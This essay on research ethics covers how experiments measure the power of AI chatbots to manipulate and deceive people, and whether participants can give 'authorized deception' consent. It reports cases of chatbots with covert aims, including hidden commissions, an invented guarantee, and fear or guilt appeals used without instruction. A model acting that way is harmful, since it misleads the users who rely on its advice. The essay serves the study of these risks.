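# Consent to Possible Deception in Studies of AI Manipulation

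## Why measuring AI manipulation conflicts with informed consent

Authorized deception is a consent procedure in which researchers tell people before a study that they will or may be deceived, but not how, and the people agree to take part. It matters to AI research because governments and AI companies want to know how well a chatbot could mislead a person, and nobody has found a reliable way to measure this without having a chatbot try to mislead people.

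Software is a poor substitute for human participants in manipulation experiments, so researchers need real people, who are entitled to know what they are agreeing to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out that manipulation succeeds only when a person changes their view, and that tests on simulated users are only as good as the simulation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice, then tested existing automated methods for detecting manipulative language. The methods' scores did not track how far the participants' beliefs had moved.

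### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is using communication to change what someone believes, wants or does, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or exploiting a weakness, so that the person cannot properly weigh it. Deception is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, through a lie or a misleading omission.

Suppose a woman with £5,000 to save asks a chatbot for advice, and it recommends a five-year savings bond. The chatbot persuades her fairly if it tells her that it works for the company selling the bond, gives the true interest rate, mentions that she cannot withdraw the money for five years, and argues that the bond suits her anyway. It manipulates her if its operator earns a commission on every bond and has instructed it to sell bonds without mentioning the commission. Every figure it gives her may still be true,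 but she has no reason to discount the advice as she would a salesman's. It deceives her if it tells her that a state guarantee covers the bond when no such guarantee exists.

These terms overlap more than the example suggests. If the operator doesn't mention the commission so that she will think the advice is impartial, the omission is misleading, and the manipulation is also deception. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, and deception as the kind of manipulation that instils false beliefs. But manipulation doesn't require falsehood. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that guilt-trips someone into donating to charity. The same paper warns against defining manipulation as whatever bypasses reason, because that would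 include the ordinary testimony people accept without consciously reasoning about it, which is not considered manipulation.

Usage varies between authors as well. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. A figure for "AI persuasion" may therefore cover only fair argument or both fair and unfair means, and in practice it usually covers both. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, notes that people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to use both rational and manipulative tactics. When Akbulut and colleagues gave a model a covert goal but did not tell it to use manipulative tactics, 8.8% of its replies in conversations about public policy still contained at least one, such as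 an appeal to fear or guilt. The share was 30.3% when they explicitly told it to use them.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds broad agreement that a deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. It is debatable whether a chatbot intends or thinks anything, but an experiment can mostly avoid this question because the researchers write the chatbot's instructions. If they tell it to invent a guarantee, they are the ones who intend the deception.

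### How a conversation experiment works

Most studies in this field share one design. Participants first rate how far they agree with a statement, say "a five-year bond is a good place for my savings", from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). A computer then assigns each of them at random either to a conversation with the persuading chatbot or to a control condition, often a chat about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran three experiments of this type with more than 76,000 participants, which it describes in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

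The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end:

$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the control group finishes at 51 and the chatbot group at 62. The effect is 11 points rather than 12, because the control group moved one point without any persuasion (people reconsider, or move the slider carelessly). Researchers can attribute the other 11 points to the chatbot because, with random assignment, the two groups differ at the outset only by chance. The first rating mainly adds precision. Opinions about savings bonds vary far more between people than one conversation will shift them, so a statistical model that accounts for each person's first rating can detect the shift more easily.

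Researchers can extend the design to deception by adding a group that talks to a lying chatbot. The difference between this group and the one with the honest chatbot is the effect of the lie, beyond the effect of the conversation.

A point, which papers often call a "percentage point" or "pp", is one hundredth of the scale. Shen and colleagues chose a continuous 0–100 slider over a scale with a few steps because it registers small shifts and because fewer people get stuck at the top or bottom. Simon compares a ten-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. A mean shift of ten points could come from everybody moving by ten or from one person in five moving by fifty, and the difference would matter a good deal for a risk such as fraud.

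Some studies report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing by it gives a unit that carries over from one questionnaire to another:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If ratings of the bond have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 11-point effect is 0.44 standard deviations. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group would score higher than about 67% of the control group. The same 11 points would be a larger effect in standard deviations among people whose ratings were more alike, because their standard deviation would be smaller.

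### What the June 2026 study measured

Such numbers matter because they have become large compared with what people can achieve. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026), a study by AISI, Oxford and other universities, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The experiments compared AI models with crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. The AI also beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and the crowd workers by 8.2.

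Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Limiting the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, did close it, which suggests that the AI's advantage lies in how much information it can deliver. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence over the control group, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity.

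These effects were measured straight after the conversation, and most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect no longer was. The decay would offer little protection to someone persuaded to buy a savings bond or make a fraudulent transfer, since they may send the money the same afternoon.

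The study measured open persuasion. Participants did not know whether their partner was a human or an AI, but the partner argued for a position on a UK policy or asked for a donation, and the researchers had prompted the models to persuade with information. They did not compare truthful persuaders with lying ones, so the results cannot be used to estimate what the invented guarantee would add. Worryingly, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up, and accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large changes of opinion. But those inaccuracies were by-products of an effort to inform. A falsehood chosen for its effect might work better, or it might be easier to catch. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen,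 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, treats deception as a capability separate from persuasion and reports that AI systems beat humans at it too.

Akbulut and colleagues came closer to the savings example. Their research involved 10,101 people overall. In the financial part, they told participants that they were trying out an AI investment platform. Each participant divided a hypothetical sum (£1,000 in Britain) between a stable fund and a risky one, both fictitious, then talked to a chatbot with a covert goal of promoting one of them, and then divided the sum again. More people switched the fund they favoured after talking to the chatbot than after reading one-sided information cards. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the hidden aim, since a chatbot that was open about its aim might also have been more persuasive than the cards. The researchers did not cause real losses because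 they considered it indefensible to induce real harm in an experiment. But they still had to give participants a false account of the study, so the rules on consent apply.

### Informed consent, ethics boards and debriefing

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) describes the aim as disclosing all critical information, which people must also understand well enough to make a choice. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires researchers to explain the study's purposes, procedures, length and any foreseeable risks, and to make clear that participants can leave at any time without penalty. More generally, people must receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding, which for a saver would almost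 certainly include the commission.

An ethics board, which American universities call an institutional review board (IRB), can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it. Under the eCFR rules, an IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no tie to the institution. The members weigh the risks to participants against the benefits and the importance of the knowledge. They are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying that knowledge, such as the chance that a fraudster might learn from a paper on AI manipulation. A board may also let researchers leave out parts of the consent information if the risk is minimal, the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Comparable bodies elsewhere include the Oxford committee and AISI board that approved the June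 2026 study, and the internal Google DeepMind committee, chaired by independent academics, that supervised the investment experiment.

Debriefing is the conversation or text at the end of a study in which researchers tell participants what was false or hidden, why, and what is true. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a textbook definition that gives debriefing two purposes, to increase participants' understanding and to remove any harmful effects of the deception. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, reproduced in Defiance College's *APA Ethics Guidelines*, requires researchers to explain a deception as early as is feasible and to let participants withdraw their data. (The association is revising the code; APA's *Ethics Committee Presents* lists a session on the draft for August 2026.) AI studies have debriefed participants with some care. Akbulut and colleagues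 used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, gave a structured correction to everyone they had exposed to potentially false claims.

### Where the two demands collide

Suppose researchers want to know how many people the hidden commission would sway. Full disclosure would mean telling participants on the consent form that the chatbot earns money on the bond and will not mention it. The woman with £5,000 would then know what the manipulation depends on hiding, and the experiment would measure how people respond to a disclosed commission. The conflict is even clearer with the invented guarantee, because the chatbot could not deceive her with it once she had read on the consent form that it was false.

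If the consent form discloses nothing, the study can still measure manipulation, but the participant can't make an informed choice about taking part. She thinks she is signing up for a product trial. Athabasca University's *Principle E* calls this a serious ethical dilemma, since participants might have declined had they known the truth. Debriefing can correct her belief about the guarantee, but only after she has taken part.

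The psychologists' code can permit such studies. It allows deception when the value of the research justifies it and no effective non-deceptive method is feasible, but it prohibits deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. In much of psychology, the requirement to rule out non-deceptive methods is a useful check, because the deception is only a means of studying something else, such as conformity or memory, and a board can ask whether an honest design would work. When deception is itself the subject, researchers can nearly always answer that it would not. The decision then depends mostly on whether the knowledge is worth having, which the board has to judge before anyone has the results.

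Authorized deception is a compromise between the two. In a notice on the consent form, the researchers tell participants that they will talk to one or more partners and that some may be deceptive, but not which ones. In such cases, Brown University has researchers say that they will not explain some parts of the study until it has ended. Anyone who dislikes the idea can leave at that point. A computer then randomly assigns those who stay to an honest or a deceptive partner. After they have talked and given their ratings, the researchers debrief them and reveal which kind of partner each of them had. The woman with the savings would have agreed that she might be lied to, without knowing that the guarantee was a lie.

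She would also have received a warning, which might make her examine the guarantee more closely than she would at home, or distrust a chatbot that was telling the truth about the interest rate. The experiment measures the AI's effect on people who have been warned, but a risk assessment usually needs the unwarned effect, the change the AI would cause in people who had received no warning. Researchers have to estimate that effect from the experiment's results.

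## Authorized deception and the first tests of whether it changes results

The idea of asking people to agree to deception in advance dates from the 1970s. Stanley Milgram, the psychologist whose obedience experiments had led volunteers to believe they were giving another person painful electric shocks, proposed an early version in *Subject Reaction* (1977). He suggested asking a pool of people for general consent before inviting any of them to a particular study. They would have accepted that psychologists sometimes mislead participants, but would not know whether a given study was deceptive.

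In a 1996 article, and again in 2004 with Franklin Miller, the bioethicist David Wendler proposed that researchers ask for consent to deception in each individual study. Unlike the people in Milgram's pool, participants would know that the particular study they were joining was deceptive. Wendler and Miller thought the psychologists' ethics code left a gap, because researchers could meet all its conditions without ever letting people decide whether to take part in a deceptive study.

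### The model notice

Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, called the procedure "authorized deception" and wrote a notice for it. A placebo is a treatment that has no active ingredient but can still relieve symptoms because the patient expects it to. Researchers studying that expectation often have to create a false one. Miller and colleagues criticise an experiment in which asthma patients inhaled salt water after researchers had told them it was a drug that would open or narrow their airways. The published article stated that all the patients had given informed consent, although nobody had told them they might receive a placebo.

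Miller and colleagues were especially interested in the balanced placebo design. Researchers give half the participants a drug and the other half a placebo. Within each half, they tell some people that they received the drug and the others that they received the placebo. This separates the drug's effects from the effects of expecting it, but it requires lying to two of the four groups. Researchers don't have to lie in an ordinary drug trial, where participants know they will get either the drug or a placebo but aren't told which.

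One team that had used the design with the stimulant dexamfetamine wrote on its consent form that some information or instructions "may be inaccurate". Miller and colleagues credited the team with seeing the ethical problem but called the wording an understatement at best. "Inaccurate" could describe a misprinted dose, so participants can't tell from it that anyone plans to mislead them, and "may" is too weak when the researchers already know that they will lie to half the participants. Miller and colleagues thought it more accurate to state that some participants will be misled or deceived.

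Their own notice opens with the admission that "the investigators have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study". The word "intentionally" rules out a mistake, and "have" makes the deception certain, but the reader cannot tell which aspects are false. The reason given next is that the study could not produce valid results without the deception.

The next sentence limits what the researchers can lie about. It states that an independent ethics committee has determined that the form accurately describes the major risks and benefits. Participants cannot check this themselves, so they have to rely on people who have seen the whole plan and have no stake in the research. If the savings experiment used this notice, the researchers could mislead the woman about whom the chatbot worked for, but not about whether her own £5,000 was at stake. The notice ends by promising that the investigator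 will explain the misdescribed aspects of the study to her when she has finished.

The committee's assurance is weaker than it sounds. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* points out that different parts of a study may trouble different people, perhaps for religious or personal reasons, and that there may be no satisfactory way to check this without discussing the details with them. It also predicts that participants will try to work out what the researchers have misdescribed, with unpredictable effects on the results.

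Miller and colleagues took seriously the danger that the notice would change a study's results, and proposed an experiment to measure it. Researchers would randomly give some surgical patients a consent form with the notice and others a form without it, then compare how much pain relief each group reported from a placebo. They suspected that the notice would make no difference. They also argued that if the notice discouraged people from enrolling, this would be a reason not to hide the deception, since it would show that eligible people did not want to be deceived. A study of stroke care had found no substantial effect on enrolment, but its researchers had told patients only that they were withholding details about its purpose, a milder admission than saying they might deceive them.

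### False shocks and a false verdict

Miller and colleagues could draw on two earlier experiments. In the first, published in 1974, Holmes and Bennett told one group of psychology students that psychologists occasionally use deception to get unbiased responses, and told another group nothing about deception. They then told both groups to expect two to eight painful electric shocks at random times after a red light came on. No shocks followed. The researchers measured the students' pulse and breathing rates and asked how anxious they felt. The two groups' reactions did not differ.

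Miller and colleagues recognised that this is weak evidence about authorized deception, because the students heard about deception in "a few experiments" and not in the one they were in. The threat of shocks was also a lie unusually likely to work even on people who suspected it. A student who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the shocks are a bluff still has good reason to be nervous when the red light comes on.

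In 1986, Wiener and Erker tested whether warning participants about possible deception changed a study's results. They had 68 psychology undergraduates read a summary of the arguments from a real rape trial and judge how responsible the defendant and the complainant were. Before the reading, they told half the students, correctly, that the defendant had been found guilty, and told the other half that the verdict was not guilty. Half the students had signed a consent form containing the words "you may be purposefully misinformed", and the rest had signed a standard form. The stated verdict influenced the students' judgements, and Wiener and Erker found no sign that the warning altered this influence.

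Hertwig and Ortmann (2008), in *Deception in Experiments*, a review of how deception affects experimental results, report that students gave similar verdicts, sentences and attributions of responsibility with and without the warning, but that the process by which they arrived at their attributions differed significantly.

### How much a small study can miss

A finding of "no significant difference" is only as informative as the study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If two groups have the same number of people, *n*, the smallest effect that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

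$$d_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

in standard deviations. The square root is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance alone makes the two averages differ. A difference has to reach 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual 5% test of significance, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 above that line for four studies in five to pass it.

Wiener and Erker had 34 people with the warning and 34 without. The smallest bias they had an 80% chance of detecting was therefore 2.80 times the square root of 2/34, or 0.68 standard deviations. In the savings example, where ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, this would be a bias of 17 points. The AI in the June 2026 study moved opinion by about 13 points altogether. With the same spread of ratings, researchers with 34 people per group would miss a 13-point bias more than four times in ten. They would need about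 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.2 standard deviations, or five points.

Even this is generous to the 1986 experiment. The formula applies to a simple comparison between warned and unwarned people, but what matters for research on deception is whether the warning weakened the effect of the lie. To find out, Wiener and Erker had to take the gap between students who had read "guilty" and those who had read "not guilty", and compare its size in the warned and unwarned halves. That comparison involves four groups of about 17 people, and each adds its own chance error:

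$$2.80 \times \sqrt{\frac{4}{17}} \approx 1.36$$

The study had an 80% chance of detecting the warning's influence only if the warning changed the effect of the false verdict by at least about 1.36 standard deviations. Few lies have an effect that large, so even if the warning had completely cancelled an effect of ordinary size, the study would probably still have reported no significant change.

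### A placebo cream with a warning

Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, ran almost the test that Miller and colleagues had asked for, but with healthy volunteers instead of patients. They recruited 40 people, mostly students, and paid them $20 each. Everyone read in the consent form that the study would compare a new anaesthetic cream, Alevocaine, with a regular moisturiser, but both creams were the same moisturiser. For 20 participants, chosen at random, the form ended with the 2005 notice, almost word for word, and the experimenter also read it aloud so that nobody could miss it.

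The experimenter, in a white coat, then applied brief pulses of heat to each person's forearm to find the temperatures they would rate as 6 and 3 out of 10 for pain. Next, the experimenter gave eight pulses on the skin under each cream, using the level 6 temperature for the ordinary cream but secretly lowering it to level 3 for "Alevocaine" so that the cream seemed to work. Finally, the experimenter gave one test pulse under each cream, both at level 6. The placebo effect was the difference between the pain ratings for these two test pulses.

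That difference averaged 1.05 points in the group with the notice and 1.40 in the group without it. The gap between the groups was far from significant (p = 0.57, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time), so Martin and Katz concluded that authorized deception does not affect the size of the placebo effect.

Their numbers support something weaker. The effect was a quarter smaller among the warned participants, and the individual results varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 1.43 and 2.35 points. The standard error of the gap is therefore

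$$\sqrt{\frac{1.43^2}{20} + \frac{2.35^2}{20}} \approx 0.62$$

and the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from the notice reducing the placebo effect by 1.6 points to the notice increasing it by 0.9. A reduction of 0.7 points, half of the unwarned effect, lies comfortably inside that range. The warned group did show a clear placebo effect, so an explicit notice did not abolish it. Whether it weakened the effect remains open.

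The study is more informative about how people reacted to the notice. Nobody declined to take part after reading it, and nobody withdrew their data after the debriefing (although with 20 people, a true refusal rate as high as 14% could still produce no refusals). When asked how they felt when they read the notice, 90% said curious and intrigued, 30% reported some anxiety, and one person was angry. Much as the antidepressant paper had predicted, 85% had wondered which parts of the study were false.

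At the end, Martin and Katz asked people in each group whether they would have preferred the other form. Nineteen of the 20 who had read the notice were content to have read it, and 13 of those clearly preferred it. Some said they would have felt angry or cheated without it. But 17 of the 20 who had not read it were content not to have known, and none of them reported the anger that some warned participants had imagined. Ten of those 17 thought a warning would have made them suspicious and distorted their answers. Martin and Katz point out that people may have played down their feelings because the person asking had just deceived them.

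### People who expect deception anyway

These results also call for caution for a reason that Miller and colleagues raised about the two earlier experiments. Psychology students often know that psychologists deceive people. A student who has read about the obedience experiments may already be on guard, and a consent notice will then add little. The study would be comparing students who were warned with students who were already suspicious without a warning.

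Students had reason to be suspicious. According to figures that Hertwig and Ortmann collected, 73% of the articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 1978 involved deception. The rate fell in the 1980s, but when Hertwig and Ortmann did their own count for another leading journal, they found that more than half of its studies in 2002 still used deception.

In the placebo experiment, Martin and Katz asked participants whether they had ever wondered if Alevocaine was not a real drug. Nine of the 20 warned people said yes, as did seven of the 20 unwarned people, so suspicion was only ten percentage points more common in the warned group. Suppose that suspicion eliminates the placebo effect and that everybody else feels an effect of two points. The warned group would average 1.1 points and the unwarned group 1.3. That gap of 0.2 points is far too small for a study of 40 people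 to detect, even though suspicion in this example eliminates the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

A more favourable reading is that a notice does little harm because it hardly makes people more suspicious than they already are. This might be good enough for a laboratory that only studies undergraduates. But a study of how a chatbot would affect a pensioner at home has to measure its effect on people who are not on guard, and even an unwarned student may be too suspicious to represent them.

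### "May be deceived" and "will be deceived"

The wording that Miller and colleagues preferred on ethical grounds may also be the most likely to change behaviour. In a 1987 experiment by Finney, participants did a version of Solomon Asch's line-judgement task, in which a person compares the lengths of lines after other people in the room have given obviously wrong answers. Finney told one group that they "may be deceived" and another that they "will be deceived", and gave a third group no consent information. The group with no information went along with the wrong answers 1.9 times on average. The "may" group did so 2.3 times, which was not significantly different, and the "will" group did so 4.1 times.

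The certain wording, but not the tentative wording, roughly doubled the behaviour the experiment was meant to measure. This increase is strange, since people who know they are being tricked ought to find the group easier to resist.

Hertwig and Ortmann reviewed eight experiments on foreknowledge of deception, including Finney's. The results were mixed, but they found that more concrete foreknowledge tended to change people's behavior more. Telling people only that deception sometimes happens usually had no effect. In 1983, for example, Allen told some participants that "a few experiments" require deception, and they cooperated about as much as others in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. In a 1974 experiment on whether the sight of weapons makes people more aggressive, Turner and Simons had an accomplice tell some participants that the weapons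 were probably there to influence them. These participants gave fewer electric shocks to someone who had frustrated them.

The 2005 notice falls between these cases because it states definitely that there is a deception but gives no clue about what it is. Martin and Katz detected no change in results with this notice, but their study could have detected only a very large one. A researcher who changes "will" to "may" to protect the results makes the notice less honest, which partly defeats its purpose.

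### The economists' objection

Economists object to deception for a different reason, which applies whether or not participants mind being deceived. Participants in economics experiments usually earn real money that depends on their choices, and the money only works as an incentive if they believe the rules. Experimental economists therefore effectively prohibit deception, and economics journals generally do not publish studies that use it.

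Hertwig and Ortmann explain the reasoning by comparing participants' trust to a common good such as clean water. A researcher who deceives people gets a convenient design and perhaps a quicker publication, but the public stops believing what experimenters say. This harms every later researcher, including those who have never lied to anyone. Economists don't trust researchers to judge whether their own deception is justified, because those researchers benefit from it.

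A consent notice might help with this, because if researchers always disclosed deception on the form, people could trust any study whose form did not mention it. But this would work only if nearly all researchers did it, and Miller and colleagues noted that the practice was still not routine by 2005.

Suspicion of deception can spoil an experiment. In 1987 MacCoun and Kerr reported that one of six people in a mock jury study had suffered a real epileptic seizure. Three of the five bystanders later said they had doubted it was genuine, and two looked around for hidden observers while they helped. The only person who went to help promptly had never taken a psychology course. If the study had been about helping behaviour, the researchers would have recorded the others' hesitation as apathy.

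Hertwig and Ortmann also found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious with unsuspicious participants. In ten, the suspicious participants conformed less. In Allen's 1966 study, they went along with the group 12% of the time, compared with 26% for the others. But these comparisons are not randomised. Independent-minded people may be both harder to sway and quicker to suspect a trick, and someone who has resisted the group may decide only afterwards that it was a set-up.

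The economists are mainly worried about later studies, where having been deceived seems to matter more than having been told about deception. Christensen tested this in 1977 with verbal conditioning, a procedure in which an experimenter rewards certain words to get people to use them more often. It worked on participants who had merely heard that experiments may involve manipulation, but not on those whom an experimenter had tried to manipulate in an earlier session and then debriefed. Cook, Calder and colleagues had similarly concluded in *Demand Characteristics and three conceptions of the frequently deceived subject* (1970) that experiencing deception and knowing about it are not equivalent. If that is right, a notice may do less damage than the debriefing that follows it, at least for people who come back for another study.

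More recent work has found less cause for concern. In 2008 Jamison, Karlan and Schechter reported an experiment in which they misled some participants about who their partner was, then invited everyone back weeks later to play games for money. The deceived and undeceived participants cooperated and shared about equally. But only around 55% returned, and there were weak signs that deceived women were less likely to come back. A replication by Barrera and Simpson lost only 8% of its participants and found no differences in behaviour.

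### A larger test, of one kind of deception

*Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) used far larger samples, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In the first study, 927 people flipped a coin ten times and reported the results, earning five cents for each winning flip. In the second, 1,209 people rolled a die and could earn up to 50 cents depending on the number they reported. Nobody else could see the coin or the die, so participants could cheat, and as a group they cheated modestly. Honest reports would have earned 25 cents on average, but participants claimed about 29 cents in the first study and 34.5 in the second.

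The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told the study's true purpose, only part of it, or a false one. In the second study, they added a group who read that the research was about "Juggling Clowns", an absurd claim meant to provoke suspicion. This claim made people more suspicious, but the researchers found no robust evidence that any of the descriptions affected how honestly people reported their results. People who remembered earlier deceptions were more suspicious and paid closer attention to the stated purpose, but they were no more or less honest than those who did not.

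With about 300 people in each group, these studies had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.23 standard deviations, a third of the size that the 1986 study could reliably detect. This makes them the best of the null results, but they support only a narrow claim. Rahwan and colleagues tested false-purpose deception, in which researchers mislead people about what a study is for, and they say their findings apply only to this form of deception, to honesty, and to one online workforce. Their participants considered it one of the least worrying kinds of deception, and 78% thought researchers should be allowed to use it. People who had never experienced deception in a study were less comfortable with it, and 31% of them expected to lose some trust in researchers if it happened.

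Only 11% of the participants in the second study reported no earlier experience of deception, so online studies, like those that use psychology students, have participants who already know about deception. The results show that a false purpose, even an obviously false one, need not change how people behave. But no group received a consent notice, so the experiment did not test what happens when researchers admit to a deception beforehand.

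### A fact about the experiment, or a partner who argues

In all the main experiments that found no effect, the researchers lied about a fact of the experiment: whether a shock was coming, a jury's verdict, an ingredient in a cream, or the purpose of a coin toss. The experimenter usually told the lie all at once, and participants who doubted it could do very little to resolve their doubt. Martin and Katz's volunteers had also felt the cream appear to work eight times before the final test, and this experience may have influenced them more than a paragraph about deception on a consent form.

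Studies of AI manipulation are different because the deceiver is a partner who is trying to change the participant's mind. The outcome is usually an opinion or a choice, which people can control more than their pulse. A participant who distrusts the partner can keep their original answer, so a null result with a placebo cream is weak evidence that authorized deception wouldn't change the results of a chatbot study.

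Of the older studies, the conformity and conditioning experiments come closest to this situation, because other people in them were trying to influence the participant. They are also the studies in which suspicion, experience or a definite notice was most often associated with a change in behaviour. But the group in Asch's task only calls out wrong answers, without giving reasons or responding to objections. The woman with £5,000 can ask the chatbot which government body backs the guarantee, and a chatbot instructed to deceive her can make one up.

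## Whether a person can consent to being deceived

Authorized deception can solve the ethical problem only if agreeing to it counts as consent. A short argument suggests that it doesn't:

1. To consent to something, a person must know what it is.
2. A person cannot know what a deception is while it is deceiving them.
3. So nobody can consent to being deceived.

Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, contrasts deception with a biopsy. A biopsy still works if the doctor describes it in full beforehand, but a lie usually doesn't work if the researcher does the same. Miller and colleagues, who wrote the model notice, concede that deception is "not consistent with fully informed consent".

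The argument depends on what "know what it is" means. If it means knowing every detail, the conclusion follows, but then almost nobody has ever consented to anything. For example, a boxer who agrees to a fight doesn't know which punches will land. If it means knowing what sort of thing will happen and within what limits, the premise is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The woman with £5,000 could know that a chatbot may lie to her about savings products for twenty minutes without knowing which of its statements are lies.

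### Poker, magic, surprise parties and drug trials

Poker players seem to consent in this way. Um points out that by sitting down to play, they accept, at least implicitly, that the others may mislead them about their cards, so a bluff isn't dishonest. Hiding an extra card up a sleeve is cheating, because nobody agreed to that. A player who falls for a bluff didn't know that this particular bet was a bluff, but did know that some bets would be bluffs and how much money was at stake.

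The audience at a magic show similarly agrees to be deceived. Many tricks depend on false beliefs about things like which hand holds the coin, though few people believe that the magician has really sawn a woman in half. If the magician borrows a watch and keeps it, the owner can complain, because they agreed to be fooled only about how the tricks work.

A surprise party is different, because the guest of honour usually hasn't agreed to be deceived. Her friends lie to her about dinner because they expect her to be pleased. Miller and colleagues note that people typically justify everyday deception by its benefit to the person they deceive. Researchers can't justify deception this way, because they deceive participants for the sake of science and society. The woman with the savings, for example, gains nothing from believing in a guarantee that doesn't exist.

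In a blinded drug trial, people agree not to be told whether they are getting the drug or a placebo, but nobody lies to them. Two defenders of the balanced placebo design wrote that it involved no more deception than any other study with placebos. Miller and colleagues think this confuses withholding a fact with stating a falsehood. Blinded trials show that consent doesn't require complete information, but they don't show that a person can consent to being lied to, for which poker and magic are better evidence.

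Consent to deception is easier to establish in a game like poker than in an experiment. Poker players know the rules before they sit down, and everyone at the table may bluff. A research participant may never have met this kind of deception before, and has only the consent form to explain its limits.

### Waiving the right not to be deceived

Um explains the poker case by saying that people have a right not to be deceived, which they can waive. The right rests on a basic interest in being in touch with reality. Research participants have a further claim to the truth about a study's purpose, methods and risks. But a waiver changes what the other person is doing, just as permission makes taking someone's money borrowing rather than stealing. On this account, an honest researcher may cause false beliefs but respects the participant's right to decide whether to allow that.

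A participant who authorizes deception decides for herself to waive her right not to be deceived. An ethics board that approves unannounced deception because the research is valuable overrides that right. Participants still have the right, but the board has decided that something else matters more. Um accepts that something important enough, such as saving a life, can justify deceiving a person who has not agreed.

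Miller and colleagues claim only that their procedure is compatible with "the spirit of informed consent". Participants can decide whether to join a study that involves deception, even though they cannot authorize the details of the deception. Um calls the procedure one of the most promising available, but objects that the notice asks for "global" consent, meaning consent to deception in the abstract, when researchers could usually be more specific without giving the deception away.

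Um suggests naming the subject of the possible lies. A researcher might say that participants may be deceived about how effective a pill is, but about nothing else. Um also suggests listing the possibilities without saying which is true, as in "this pill may be either active medication or a sugar pill". Um thinks such a list would make no difference to what people believe about the pill's effectiveness. That is doubtful, because someone who is certain of getting a painkiller probably expects more relief than someone who knows the pill may be sugar, and researchers use the balanced placebo design to study such expectations.

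In a chatbot study, researchers can truthfully tell the woman that her partner may be honest or may have instructions to deceive her, but a deceptive partner will still lie to her about the guarantee. Whether this lie wrongs her depends on whether she has waived her right to the truth about the guarantee.

### What the limits have to include

Poker players know roughly how much they can lose to a bluff. To put research participants in the same position, a consent form has to describe the major risks accurately, including the risk of acting on a false belief. *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* gives the example of a participant who misuses a real drug because she thinks it is a placebo.

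The form also has to say how long the deception will last, because a person who holds a false belief can't tell when the deception is over. Her usual right to leave is weaker than it looks, since the researchers may be hiding the fact that would make her want to leave. So she should be able to stop without giving a reason or losing money. In a sample debriefing in Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception*, participants who refuse the use of their data still receive their $15. The researchers also have to promise a debriefing and be able to deliver it.

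It also matters who does the deceiving. Miller and colleagues reject the general objection that deceptive research violates the trust between doctor and patient, because a researcher is not acting as the participant's doctor. But they think the objection is hard to answer when the researcher is also the participant's doctor. In one experiment on placebo pain relief, the specialist who misled 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome was their regular doctor. An AI company that ran a deception study inside an assistant its customers already relied on for advice would face much the same objection.

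For the savings experiment, a notice with suitable limits might read: "In this 20-minute session, the chatbot may give you false information about savings products, but about nothing else. You will not be using your own money. You can stop at any time and we will still pay you. Before you leave, we will tell you everything it said that was false."

### What potential participants said

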